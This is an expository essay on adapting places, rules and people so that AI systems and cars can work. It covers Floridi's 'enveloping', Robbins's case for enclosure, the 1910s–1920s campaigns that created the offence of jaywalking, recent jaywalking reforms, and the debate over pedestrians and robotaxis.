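# Changing people and places so that AI systems can work

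## What does it mean to fit the world to a machine?

A dishwasher cleans plates differently from a person. Someone at a sink checks each plate for dirt, scrubs harder where egg has dried on, and handles the glasses gently. The machine sprays hot water at everything for a set time. This is enough because its designers built a waterproof box to contain the spray and racks to hold the dishes, and because a person still loads and unloads it.

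There are two ways to make an AI system work on a street, in an office or on a website, and they are often combined. Engineers can improve the system until it works in the setting as it is, or somebody can change the setting, or the habits of the people there, until a system with limited abilities can work.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale University, calls the second route enveloping, and gives the dishwasher as an example. He explains in *Enveloping the World* that he took the word from robotics, where the "envelope" is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. In that usage the envelope belongs to the robot, so a longer arm enlarges it. Floridi uses the word as a verb for something people do to the robot's surroundings. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), he describes people building small environments around simple robots so that the robots'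 few abilities are enough. Another of his examples is Amazon's warehouses, which were laid out from the start for robotic shelves. Enveloping was once limited to appliances and factories, but in his view it has since spread to homes, offices and streets, much of it in the form of sensors, tags and machine-readable data.

Floridi explains why rearranging a task's surroundings helps machines so much by separating two ways in which a task can be demanding. Its complexity is the number of steps and the amount of memory it takes, and its difficulty is the skill it takes. He puts each on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching on a light is low on both. Tying shoelaces takes few steps but very deft fingers, so it is simple but difficult. Washing dishes takes many steps but little skill, and ironing shirts is high on both. Machines handle many steps easily but do poorly at tasks that need skill. So the promising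 approach is to change the task's surroundings until it needs less skill, even if the number of steps goes up enormously. Nike did this in 2016 with a shoe that tightens itself using a sensor, a battery, a motor and cables, so nobody had to build a robot that could tie laces.

Floridi's map is less precise than it looks. Computer scientists have an agreed measure of complexity, but Floridi had to define his own scale of difficulty, and a task's place on it depends on how capable robots are at the time.

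An envelope can also consist only of rules. The rules of chess define every legal move, so DeepMind's program AlphaZero could train by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, without records of human play. The rules of football only forbid certain things that players might do with a ball, so nobody can generate football from them. Floridi expects AI to do very well at activities that people can turn into something like chess.

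Floridi concludes that AI acts successfully without intelligence. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) credits much of the success of digital technology to the devices, sensors and data with which people have filled the world, and which let machines replace people without understanding anything. In a conversation between Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis (2025), Floridi extended the point to chatbots, saying that readers now cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, just as a visitor who sees clean dishes cannot tell whether the host or the dishwasher cleaned them.

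*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) rejects the description of language models as free of intelligence, and also questions whether they count as agents. The dishwasher example can't settle the matter, because if we can't tell from clean plates how they got clean, we also can't tell that the process lacked intelligence. Floridi's denial rests on a separate argument, borrowed from the philosopher John Searle, that computers handle symbols without understanding them. Floridi's point about surroundings holds whichever side is right, because intelligent people also work better in places arranged for the job.

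### Four things that can change

When a system does not yet work in some place, the deployer (the company or public body that puts it to use) may get it working by changing any of four things.

One option is to change the system itself. A team at Carlos III University of Madrid did this with TEO, a humanoid robot weighing about 80 kilograms. They got it to iron shirts at an ordinary ironing board, though a person still had to put the shirt on the board.

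People can also change the physical or digital setting to suit a machine. Floridi (2015), in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines people buying furniture with longer legs so that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can get underneath, and admits he wishes his own house suited the Roomba better.

A city could also change its rules, for example by closing a road to pedestrians and cyclists so that driverless cars encounter fewer unexpected situations. Scott Robbins considers this possibility in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019).

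People can also change their behaviour. Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), reports that many American high-school students spent most of their final year practising the kinds of question likely to appear on computer-scored college entrance tests.

An accommodation is a change to a setting, a rule or people's conduct, made so that a machine or AI system can work. The term is broader than enveloping as Floridi first used it, because enveloping suggests someone designing a space, and nobody designed the students' final year. Others have broadened Floridi's term in a similar way. In a Syndicate symposium on his work, the ethicist Alessandro Blasimme takes it to include restructuring whole institutions, such as health care, and reforming norms and regulations so that people come to trust decisions made by AI.

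In practice, these kinds of change overlap. A city can keep people out of the road with a ban, which works only if they obey it, or with a fence, which relies less on obedience. The choice still matters because a fence costs the city money, while under a ban pedestrians have to watch where they walk and may be fined.

### Using a system only where it works

A deployer can also leave the world as it is and narrow the system's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which its makers designed it. In driving, engineers call these the "operational design domain". A Roomba works on one floor of one home, and Robbins points out that its owner can inspect that floor beforehand for anything likely to cause trouble. In 2019, Floridi found it plausible that a driverless shuttle could serve an airport, but implausible that one could replace the school bus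 in his village, where the driver has to manage country roads, snow and missing satellite coverage.

An operator can raise an AI system's success rate by narrowing the conditions it works in or by changing the world within those conditions, and the success rate alone doesn't show which the operator did. Suppose a driverless shuttle fails in snow and handles cyclists badly. Its operator can leave it in the depot on snowy days and run it only on streets that cyclists don't use. The streets stay the same, and some would-be passengers go without the service. Or the operator can persuade the city to clear snow from the shuttle's route before other streets and to ban bicycles from it. The shuttle then runs on more days, but cyclists who may never ride in it have to take a longer route.

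An operator who picks an airport for its shuttle changes nothing there, but airports are already tightly controlled. The shuttle benefits from arrangements that other people made earlier for other reasons.

No one can check any of this if the maker doesn't say what conditions the system is meant for. Robbins complained in 2019 that Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not specify which roads or weather its automated driving was intended for.

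### Enclosure as a safety measure

Floridi uses enveloping to explain which machines succeed. Robbins makes it a test of which machines people should accept.

Robbins starts from the complaint that machine-learning systems are black boxes, meaning that nobody can give the reasons for a particular decision. A common response is to demand explainable systems. Robbins agrees that a person refused a loan deserves reasons, but he would rather keep opaque systems out of such decisions than try to make them explainable. In other cases, he thinks the demand can do harm. A program that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and benign may work well precisely because it does not rely on reasons a dermatologist could put into words, so requiring such reasons may remove the benefit.

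He argues that people need to know everything around the black box, and he names five things. The first is the training data, since a program trained mostly on pale skin will do poorly on dark skin. The second is the boundaries, meaning the situations the machine can meet, and the third is the inputs, the combined data that its sensors or code take in from those situations. The fourth is the function, the job people give the machine, without which nobody can test whether it does the job well. The fifth is the outputs, which are all the things the machine can do, wanted or not. For a drone with a machine gun, these include firing the gun, whatever the drone is for.

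A machine's inputs, outputs and surroundings have to be judged together. The Go-playing program AlphaGo could take in live video from every street in the world and still be harmless, because it can only output a legal move in Go. A machine with whirling blades and unknown inputs might be fine in a sealed arena. The problem is open-ended inputs combined with dangerous outputs, and Robbins thought driverless cars had both. He argued that a proper envelope for them would have signals built into the road, no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and no way for the cars to leave the zone. He concluded that if such an envelope is too hard to build, using the machine is unethical.

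That last step is severe because it gives no weight to the danger posed by the human drivers the cars would replace. Robbins addresses Elon Musk's charge that opponents of autonomous cars are causing deaths, but he mainly replies that AI has plenty of opportunities to succeed elsewhere.

His favourable examples also depend on how users behave, which is part of a program's envelope although he does not list it. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. The worst outcome is a missed case, and Robbins argues that this leaves the caller no worse off than without the program. That is true only if operators listen as carefully as before. If they come to wait for the alert, a missed case does more harm than he allows.

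Robbins also accepts that his test excludes general-purpose AI, which would have many tasks and unlimited inputs. In 2019 he wrote that no such AI was on the horizon, but hundreds of millions of people now use general-purpose systems for whatever task comes up. Nobody can list these systems' inputs in advance, so his advice has to shift towards their outputs, meaning what they can send, buy, delete or run.

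Robbins does not treat enclosure as good in itself. A well-enclosed machine may be useless or built for a vile purpose, and the envelope itself may be wrong. He imagines public money going into roads for driverless cars while people who can't afford such cars are left with crumbling ones. He also imagines machines that rely on sensors implanted in people and so can't detect anyone who refuses the implant. He wants people to know what envelope a machine needs before they adopt it, while they can still decide that the drawbacks are too great.

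### When the aim moves too

Winner, a political theorist, worried about a change that is harder to see than a closed road. He thought that in large technical systems people often change their aims to suit their tools, and that choosing a tool for an aim and judging the result by that aim is the exception. He called this change of aims reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, the wish to get about becomes the wish to own a car. Speed-reading courses treat reading as the intake of information per minute, which makes someone who reads slowly and stops to think a bad reader.

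The computer-scored tests show where accommodation starts to become reverse adaptation. A scoring machine of the 1970s could register only pencil marks in boxes. Students who practised filling in boxes were changing their conduct, but they might still have cared about good writing. Winner quotes an official of the testing organisation, who passed on a warning from teachers that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests didn't require it. Schools that did so would change their aim and lose the standard they needed to judge the test inadequate. By contrast, a household that buys a taller sofa for its Roomba still wants a clean floor and can tell whether it has one.

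This evidence is thin because Winner offers illustrations but no measurements, and the official was reporting a fear about what schools would do. Winner's claim is also more modest than his book's subtitle, *Technics-out-of-Control*, suggests. He denies that technology has broken free of human wants altogether. He also does not call the spread of technical standards into the rest of life strictly necessary, although he finds it hard to see how it could be avoided in the long run.

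Floridi shares some of the worry and explains it with a parable about a marriage. One spouse, who stands for smart technology, does more and more of the housework but is rigid and intolerant of mistakes. The other, who stands for the technology's users, is adaptable and increasingly lazy. They cannot divorce. The marriage works because the adaptable spouse has arranged everything around the rigid one, without either of them planning it.

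Still, he does not conclude that people should refuse to adapt. He notes that most already live in square rooms because bricks and straight saw cuts made such rooms easy to build. He would reject the worst distortions, accept those that hardly matter, such as the length of a sofa's legs, and try to design better arrangements before poor ones become established. That seems right, and it fits both Robbins's case and Winner's. Accommodation is neither good nor bad in itself. Closing the road to pedestrians may save lives, but it also takes the road away from people who walk. Judging an accommodation requires asking who gave something up and whether people still measure the result by what they originally wanted.

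The same question applies to "aligned", a word AI researchers use for success. On a common working definition, an AI system is aligned when its aims and behaviour match what people intend or value, regardless of how the match came about. Suppose a school values essays and has a machine that can score only pencil marks. Engineers could build a machine that reads essays well, or the school could, over some years, stop caring about essays. Under this definition the machine is aligned in both cases, although in the second nobody has changed the machine. Philosophers have ways of trying to tell such cases apart, but the definition includes none of them.

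## Did cars succeed by changing pedestrians?

In the 1910s and 1920s, drivers were killing pedestrians on American city streets, which had been full of people on foot when cars arrived. Many residents asked cities to force cars to go slowly, but pedestrians gave up most of the road instead. Historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) argues that Americans had to change their idea of what a street was for before engineers could rebuild streets for cars, and that car dealers, manufacturers and motoring clubs worked hard to bring about that change. Other historians think the public simply wanted cars.

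### The street in 1910

In 1910, pedestrians, pushcart sellers, streetcars, horse-drawn wagons and children at play shared the road. Kansas City's streets had no traffic lights, stop signs or lanes in the early 1900s, according to *Kansas City invented the crime of 'jaywalking'* (2026), a history by KCUR, the city's public radio station. Most people thought that anyone could use a street as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others, and that a driver who went faster than a horse-drawn vehicle was solely to blame for any harm that followed.

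Most judges sided with pedestrians. One ruled in 1913 that Chicago's streets belonged to the city and not to motorists, and another Illinois judge later struck down a rule requiring pedestrians to use crosswalks or cross at right angles. Juries also tended to side with pedestrians. A safety expert said in 1923 that the average juror wanted the car's owner to pay, whoever had caused the accident.

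In 1906, the median state speed limit for city driving was ten miles an hour, and local authorities often set lower limits. Indiana's limit started at eight and had risen only to ten by 1919. Drivers who obeyed such limits lost the main advantage of owning a car, its ability to keep up a higher speed than a horse. But police could hardly enforce the limits, and probably few drivers felt bound by them.

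Norton estimates that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. In an article from the University of Virginia (2006), he estimated that half of the pedestrians killed were under 18. Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to their children, and safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons.

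### The plan to slow the car down

Since police couldn't enforce the speed limits, many people wanted cars to have governors, devices that stop an engine from driving a vehicle above a set speed. In 1923, readers wrote to the *St. Louis Star* asking for compulsory governors set at 15 or 20 miles an hour. The magazine *American City* later surveyed police chiefs, and 318 favoured governors while 161 opposed them. The chiefs suggested limits from 20 to 55 miles an hour, averaging about 35. A governor set at 55 would have made little difference on a city street.

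In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring governors that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it. KCUR reports that they ran the campaign through the General Citizens' Committee and made personal freedom its theme. Voters rejected the ordinance by seven to one.

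That margin is hard to reconcile with the number of people who signed the petitions. If all the signers had voted yes, a seven-to-one defeat would have required 294,000 votes against, for a total of 336,000. A city of fewer than 420,000 people, including children, can hardly have cast that many. Many signers must therefore have stayed home or voted against what they had asked for. The result alone doesn't show whether the campaign persuaded them or whether they had signed out of anger at the deaths and then reconsidered when they thought about driving at 25 miles an hour.

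A speed governor would have changed the car without requiring pedestrians to change. Drivers would have had to go slower, and manufacturers might have sold fewer cars. Norton thinks the car industry learned more from the Cincinnati vote than from any other event. The industry won, but it also saw how many people blamed the car. As long as they did, somebody would keep proposing restrictions. The industry's long-term answer was to persuade people that cars belonged in the street and that pedestrians had to look after themselves.

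### How "jaywalker" became an offence

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and Merriam-Webster's *Why Jaywalking is Called Jaywalking* traces "jay driver", meaning someone who drove on the wrong side of the road, to Kansas in 1905. Later that year the *Kansas City Star* used "jay walker" for people who failed to keep to the right when they met others on foot. The word therefore first described people who annoyed other walkers, and it had nothing to do with cars. Drivers soon used it against pedestrians, who were calling them "joy riders". By 1909 chauffeurs in Chicago were replying that joy riding would hurt nobody if there were less jaywalking.

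Kansas City passed an ordinance against crossing outside the regular crosswalks in 1911, with fines of $5 to $50. Police made the first arrest, of Samuel Hebel, in January 1912. Norton told KCUR that one motive was money. Motoring clubs, which represented drivers, insurers and dealers, were unhappy that courts held drivers liable when they hit someone. The ordinance let drivers blame a pedestrian for walking into the road, which they could not do while pedestrians had every right to be there. A rule of that kind can help drivers in court even if no pedestrian obeys it.

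At first, hardly any pedestrians changed their behavior. In Kansas City, pedestrians told policemen to stand aside, and some women hit the policemen with parasols. The police relaxed enforcement. Other cities painted crosswalks, but most people ignored them.

Campaigners then tried ridicule, which had already worked in factories. New compensation laws had made employers responsible for industrial accidents, and safety posters shifted some of the responsibility back to workers by mocking a careless character called Otto Nobetter. City safety campaigns did much the same to pedestrians. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus denounced careless walkers through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock courts on the street and lectured them in front of a crowd. At a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

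Boy Scouts taught the new meaning of the word by handing cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. A 1921 card from Grand Rapids, Michigan, explained that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. One Michigan couple crossed everywhere except at the crosswalks and collected about 15 cards. Others called reckless motorists "jay drivers", but the name never caught on. Norton points out that it had no powerful backers and didn't fit well, since "jay" means a fool and people who hated motorists thought them arrogant.

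The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. From 1924, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents. It collected the completed forms, decided who had been at fault, and sent the statistics back for publication. George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced before the first forms came in that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, was complaining that it had become the fashion to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected the industry was responsible. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles using the word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. That is still a small number, but he takes it as a sign that many more articles blamed pedestrians without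 using the word. He gives no count of those.

Los Angeles found a way to get pedestrians to obey the rules. In 1922, groups with a stake in the city's traffic formed the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. Electric railways were represented, but car interests dominated, and the commission's president, Paul Hoffman, was Studebaker's leading salesman in the region. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student at Harvard, who drafted a traffic ordinance. He said that the old common-law rule, which gave walkers and drivers equal rights to the whole roadway, had to yield to modern transport. The city council passed the ordinance over the mayor's veto, and it took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians downtown now had to keep to crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, they had to raise a hand to stop the cars.

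The Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcing the rules while the club told people about them. For a week, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about the rules. The police then blew whistles at jaywalkers and let all but the most defiant go. Most went back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Avoiding arrests also gave judges fewer chances to apply the common law and throw the rules out. After some months the police became stricter, and by the following winter a reporter found that pedestrians were obeying the signals and police were arresting jaywalkers.

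In return, pedestrians got tunnels and the right to stop a car by raising a hand. The club proposed that the city borrow money for the tunnels so that children could walk to school safely. Voters approved, and the club picked the first forty sites. The right to stop cars was less useful. The *Los Angeles Times* noted that nobody used it, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

Car interests promoted the ordinance to other California cities. In 1928, a U.S. Commerce Department committee chaired by a Cadillac salesman adopted a version of it as the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance and recommended it to cities nationwide (Norton, 2022). Schools also taught children not to jaywalk. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 children watched the trial of a twelve-year-old accused of jaywalking, and a jury of pupils sentenced the child to wash blackboards for a week.

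Many people still crossed wherever they thought it was safe, but by 1930 their opinion of doing so had changed. Norton writes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that even most jaywalkers would by then have agreed that they were jaywalking, whereas ten years earlier most would have objected to the word. This comes close to what Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation, since people had stopped judging cars by whether they left the street safe for everyone and begun judging pedestrians by whether they got in the way of cars.

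### Did the public choose the car?

Cars might have succeeded without the campaign. *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession* (1987), an article Scott Bottles drew from his history of transport in Los Angeles, argues that residents "freely adopted" the car because they were fed up with the streetcars. The railway companies ran too few streetcars, refused to build lines across town and bribed officials. Bottles mainly disputes the theory that General Motors and its allies eliminated the streetcar in the 1940s. He shows that the railway's own managers had already decided by then to replace nearly all of their streetcars with buses.

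The figures support him on how popular cars were. Curbed LA's *Old Photos Show Evolution of Transportation in LA* (2019) gives 161,846 registered cars in Los Angeles County in 1920 and 806,264 in 1930, a fivefold rise while the city's population roughly doubled. Streetcar companies had unintentionally helped cars spread. UCLA Luskin Center's *A Century of Fighting Traffic Congestion in LA* (2020) describes how they built the city's early suburbs, which later attracted people with cars.

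Bottles also uses a fight over parking as evidence. In April 1920 the city council banned parking downtown, and within weeks protests and lost trade forced it to back down. He concludes that most residents wanted the city to make driving easier. But the council had acted because nine in ten people came downtown by streetcar, according to an essay quoted in Neatorama's *From Chaos to Order* (2020). If that is right, the ban did not affect most visitors, and its repeal is better evidence of what shopkeepers and their customers with cars wanted than of what the majority wanted. Some of those customers had good reasons to drive. The historian Virginia Scharff found that men harassed women on the streetcars and that the ban hit women hardest because they did the family shopping, according to a summary of her work on the history website Bunk.

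The order of events also counts against the idea that pedestrian rules made people buy cars. Americans bought 15.5 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927, and for most of that time courts and custom favoured people on foot. The Los Angeles ordinance came only in 1925. The motoring club's spokesman admitted that the population was already "motor-minded" by then and that pedestrian control was not hard to sell.

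However, Bottles mostly explains why people bought cars, while Norton mostly explains how drivers gained priority on the street. Buying a car didn't mean agreeing that children should stay out of the road, and Norton notes that most city families still didn't own a car when the rules changed. In *Bottles, Scott. Los Angeles and the Automobile*, a review of Bottles's book, the geographer Richard Harris (1989) found the case for popular choice persuasive up to a point, but complained that it said very little about people who were too poor, old or disabled to drive. A third historian, Clay McShane, credits much of the car's success to city planners, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car and found allies in the industry.

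Cincinnati voters rejected speed governors for cars. The result is some evidence against the view that the industry imposed cars on an unwilling public, but it is limited because it comes from a single vote on one device after a one-sided campaign.

A proper test would need a city that kept cars slow and left pedestrians alone, and Norton's sources describe none. Britain provides a partial comparison. Pedestrians there can legally cross almost any road except a motorway wherever they like, yet cars came to dominate British streets, so cars can succeed without a jaywalking law. Their success may still depend on pedestrians changing their behaviour. British children learn a drill for crossing roads, and adults wait at the kerb for a gap in the traffic, because a car can kill them even where crossing is legal. Norton describes the same fear in American cities before the ordinances, as people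 learned to keep out of the way and taught their children to look both ways.

Most likely, cars would have sold well anyway, but drivers could go fast in cities only if pedestrians got out of the way. Danger was a large part of why pedestrians did. The campaigns and ordinances turned this precaution into a duty, which gave drivers a defence when a pedestrian failed to move.

### Taking the rules back

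Almost a century later, several American states and cities have loosened these rules, mainly because of how police used them. In March 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people solely for jaywalking. Kansas City, where police had made the first arrest, removed the offence from its code that May, and Nevada replaced its criminal penalty with a $100 civil fine in June. New York City, where 463 people received a summons for jaywalking in 2023, legalised crossing outside the crosswalk and against the signal in 2024.

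California passed its law on the second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill in October 2021. According to KPBS (2021), he called unequal enforcement unacceptable but feared that the bill would encourage people to cross dangerously. The state's sheriffs had argued that if people could step out almost anywhere, drivers and pedestrians would no longer know what to expect of each other. Newsom signed a modified bill, the Freedom to Walk Act, in 2022, and it took effect in January 2023.

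The act restores less of pedestrians' freedom to use the street than its name suggests. According to Vote Smart's summary of the bill, *Limits Police Enforcement of Prohibition on Pedestrian Jaywalking*, police may no longer stop a pedestrian for certain infractions unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. Jaywalking is still prohibited, and pedestrians still have to take care. So a driver who hits someone crossing mid-block can presumably still argue that the person should not have been there, which is what the motoring clubs wanted in 1911.

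Evidence on police stops was the main argument for reform. Before the act passed, LAist reported that nearly a third of the people ticketed for jaywalking in Los Angeles over a decade were Black, compared with 9 per cent of the city's residents. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, June 2026), a University of California study, compared pedestrian deaths and injuries, and police stops, across racial groups and neighbourhoods. It used national and Californian figures on deaths and injuries from 2009 to 2022, and California's mandatory police stop records from 2018 to 2022.

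Pedestrian deaths reached a 40-year high in 2022, and California's death rate was consistently above the national average. Black pedestrians died at several times the rate of white pedestrians, and poorer neighbourhoods suffered more than richer ones. Police also stopped a disproportionate number of Black pedestrians for jaywalking. Santos and colleagues think street design is a likely cause of these gaps. Wide main roads with few crosswalks give people a reason to cross in the middle of the block, especially in neighbourhoods where cities have invested little. If they are right, the old jaywalking rule was hardest to follow for people with the fewest places to cross legally, and enforcing it evenly could still produce a racial gap in tickets. Police bias could also have contributed, but Santos and colleagues lack the detailed street data needed to separate the two causes, and they recommend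 collecting it.

The study can't show what the Freedom to Walk Act did, because its figures end just before the act took effect. More recent police records can't show this either. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) covers about 5.1 million stops by Californian police in 2024. Pedestrian stops made up 21.56 per cent of all stops of Black people and 15.43 per cent of stops of white people. But the board counts anyone who was not in a vehicle or on a bicycle as a pedestrian, including bus passengers whose fares an officer checks, and police only began recording this category in 2024. Being stopped on foot matters because officers in 2024 searched or frisked people in at least 42 per cent of pedestrian stops in every racial group, far more often than they searched people in cars.

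Early figures from elsewhere do not show the rise in deaths that opponents predicted, but they are weak evidence. Angie Schmitt, in *These U.S. Communities Are Making Safety Progress After Jaywalking Reform*, reports that Virginia had an ordinary year for pedestrian deaths in 2021. In Nevada, they rose from 82 to 85 while all traffic deaths rose by 18 per cent, but the old law still applied for about the first half of that year. Schmitt campaigns for such reforms and admits that the data are noisy. Must Read Alaska, a partisan news site, ran a headline about a 150 per cent jump in pedestrian deaths after Anchorage dropped the offence. One of its readers counted 15 deaths in 2024, and with numbers that small a few accidents can change the percentage a lot.

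Simply comparing pedestrian deaths in California before and after its act would be misleading, because deaths began to fall across the country at about the time the act took effect. GHSA's *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026), from an association of state highway safety offices, puts pedestrian deaths in 2025 at 6,732, down 7 per cent from 2024 but still 5 per cent above 2019. A drop in California might therefore have nothing to do with the act. Researchers would have to compare California with states that kept their old rules, and mid-block deaths with deaths at crossings.

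California's highway patrol must report to the legislature by 1 January 2028 on how the act has affected pedestrian safety, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). This will be difficult because nobody counts how often people jaywalk. If more pedestrians die crossing in the middle of the block, jaywalking may have become more dangerous, or people may just be doing it more often.

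## Do driverless cars need people on foot to behave differently?

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her, but federal investigators later found that Uber had not designed its software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. In the months after the crash, some supporters of the technology suggested that pedestrians should become more predictable.

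The best-known person to argue that pedestrians should adapt was Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose investment fund had backed the self-driving start-up Drive.ai. A reporter asked him whether a self-driving car could cope with someone on a pogo stick. Ng thought that many could if the person was in a crosswalk, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous in any case. He wanted the industry to work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". He told the Los Angeles Times in 2018 that people had always adjusted to new forms of transport. They had learned not to stand in front of trains, and drivers had learned to slow down near school buses because a child might run out. Crosswalks also help the software, because their markings and lights make a pedestrian easier to recognise.

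Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, wrote that he hoped Ng had been misquoted. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he attributed the remarks to a "Professor Confused" and objected that the industry had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths. Now it seemed that they would do so only if everyone else took lessons first. Brooks wrote that if governments could change people's behaviour that easily, they should start today by asking drivers not to drink, which would save thousands of lives without any new cars. Governments already ask this, but many people still drive drunk.

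Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". He said that if self-driving cars were safe only when completely separated from pedestrians and human drivers, we already had that technology in trains. Brooks made a similar point about driverless trains, most of which run behind glass walls and platform doors that keep people off the track.

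Ng had some evidence that public education can work. The head of a London start-up that models pedestrian behaviour pointed to road-safety campaigns in Germany and Austria in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. But cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved over those decades, so the figures don't show how much the campaigns contributed.

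Brad Templeton, who had worked on the problem at Google, defended a milder version of Ng's view in *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*. No car, with or without a human driver, can stop in time for somebody who darts out from behind a parked van. Pedestrians already allow for this, and Templeton thought it reasonable to expect them to continue. He also held that driverless cars must never put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do.

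Brooks was less opposed to adaptation than his post suggests. Replying to a reader, he wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, over decades. He objected to presenting the cars as nearly ready and then adding this condition. Human drivers also depend on pedestrians to take care, so the dispute is about whether driverless cars need more from pedestrians than human drivers do.

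Uber and Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said at the time that they aimed to make cars that could handle the world as it was. Waymo already had a different problem with pedestrians, some of whom repeatedly stepped in front of its cars and moved away again to see what the cars would do.

### The crossing game

Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, took this possibility seriously before the dispute began. His *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, first published online in 2016) uses game theory to work out what happens when pedestrians know that a car will stop. He compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

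Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach the same spot at the same time. In this simple example with invented numbers, whoever waits loses five seconds, and a collision is as bad for each side as losing 1,000 seconds. The first number in each cell below is the pedestrian's result, and the second is the result for the people in the car.

| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian walks** | −1,000, −1,000 | 0, −5 |
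| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

This game has two stable outcomes in which neither side has to guess. Either the pedestrian walks and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. In both cases, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

A pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver will stop. If the chance that the car keeps going is *p*, the pedestrian loses an average of 1,000 × *p* seconds by walking and always loses five by waiting. Walking is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is below one in 200, which is why people often wait even where they have the right of way. According to Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the chance that a driver is drunk or not paying attention is too high for most of us to risk walking.

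Now suppose the pedestrian knows that the car will always stop. The left-hand column of the table no longer matters, and walking is always better than waiting. Each encounter delays the car's passengers by five seconds, so 60 encounters would add five minutes to their trip. Millard-Ball imagines downtown Phoenix and San Francisco in 2050 with traffic at a standstill, people crossing wherever they like and children playing basketball in residential streets.

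A car that slows down may encourage pedestrians to cross even before it stops. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a pedestrian who compares the time a car will take to arrive with the time needed to cross, about 2.67 seconds in its example. If a car slows down whenever someone stands near the kerb, it takes longer to arrive, so crossing in front of it becomes more attractive.

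The argument depends on pedestrians being almost certain that the car will stop. Most people would count a serious collision as far worse than losing 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If they consider it as bad as losing a million seconds, they should wait unless the chance that the car won't stop is below one in 200,000. They also have to recognise the car as driverless, and the car needs enough room to brake. Where most cars still have human drivers, a person who steps out in front of a robotaxi may also step into the path of a human-driven car in the next lane.

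The usual remedies change different parts of the game. A fence removes the pedestrian's option to cross, and a fine makes crossing cost more if police issue enough of them. Millard-Ball expects that planners who want to keep traffic moving might use both and also remove some crosswalks. They could instead give streets in the centre to people on foot and have cars drop passengers at the edge. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a third outcome from his paper, in which people keep driving themselves because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait.

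Templeton suggested that if people repeatedly force cars to stop, passengers could send video of them to an enforcement office, which might use facial recognition to identify them. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that no Western city would take the political risk of automatic fines and that separate roads would take too long to build. It recommends social disapproval instead, helped by loud alarms or a remote operator who tells people through a loudspeaker to step away.

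All of these measures would put the burden on pedestrians, except giving them the streets. A company can also program its cars to be more assertive, so that pedestrians can no longer count on them to stop. This brings back some of the uncertainty that makes people wait for human drivers to pass.

### How people behave around robotaxis

Robotaxis do not always yield, even at a marked crosswalk. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) summarises a test by the *Washington Post* journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to cross his street in San Francisco. Anyone with his experience would have good reason to wait at the kerb.

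Other pedestrians have learned to trust the cars more. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, took 33 people to a zebra crossing without traffic lights in a part of a Chinese city where commercial robotaxis operate. For 20 minutes they crossed back and forth among ordinary traffic and a robotaxi that Pony.ai sent past repeatedly. The participants filled in questionnaires before and after.

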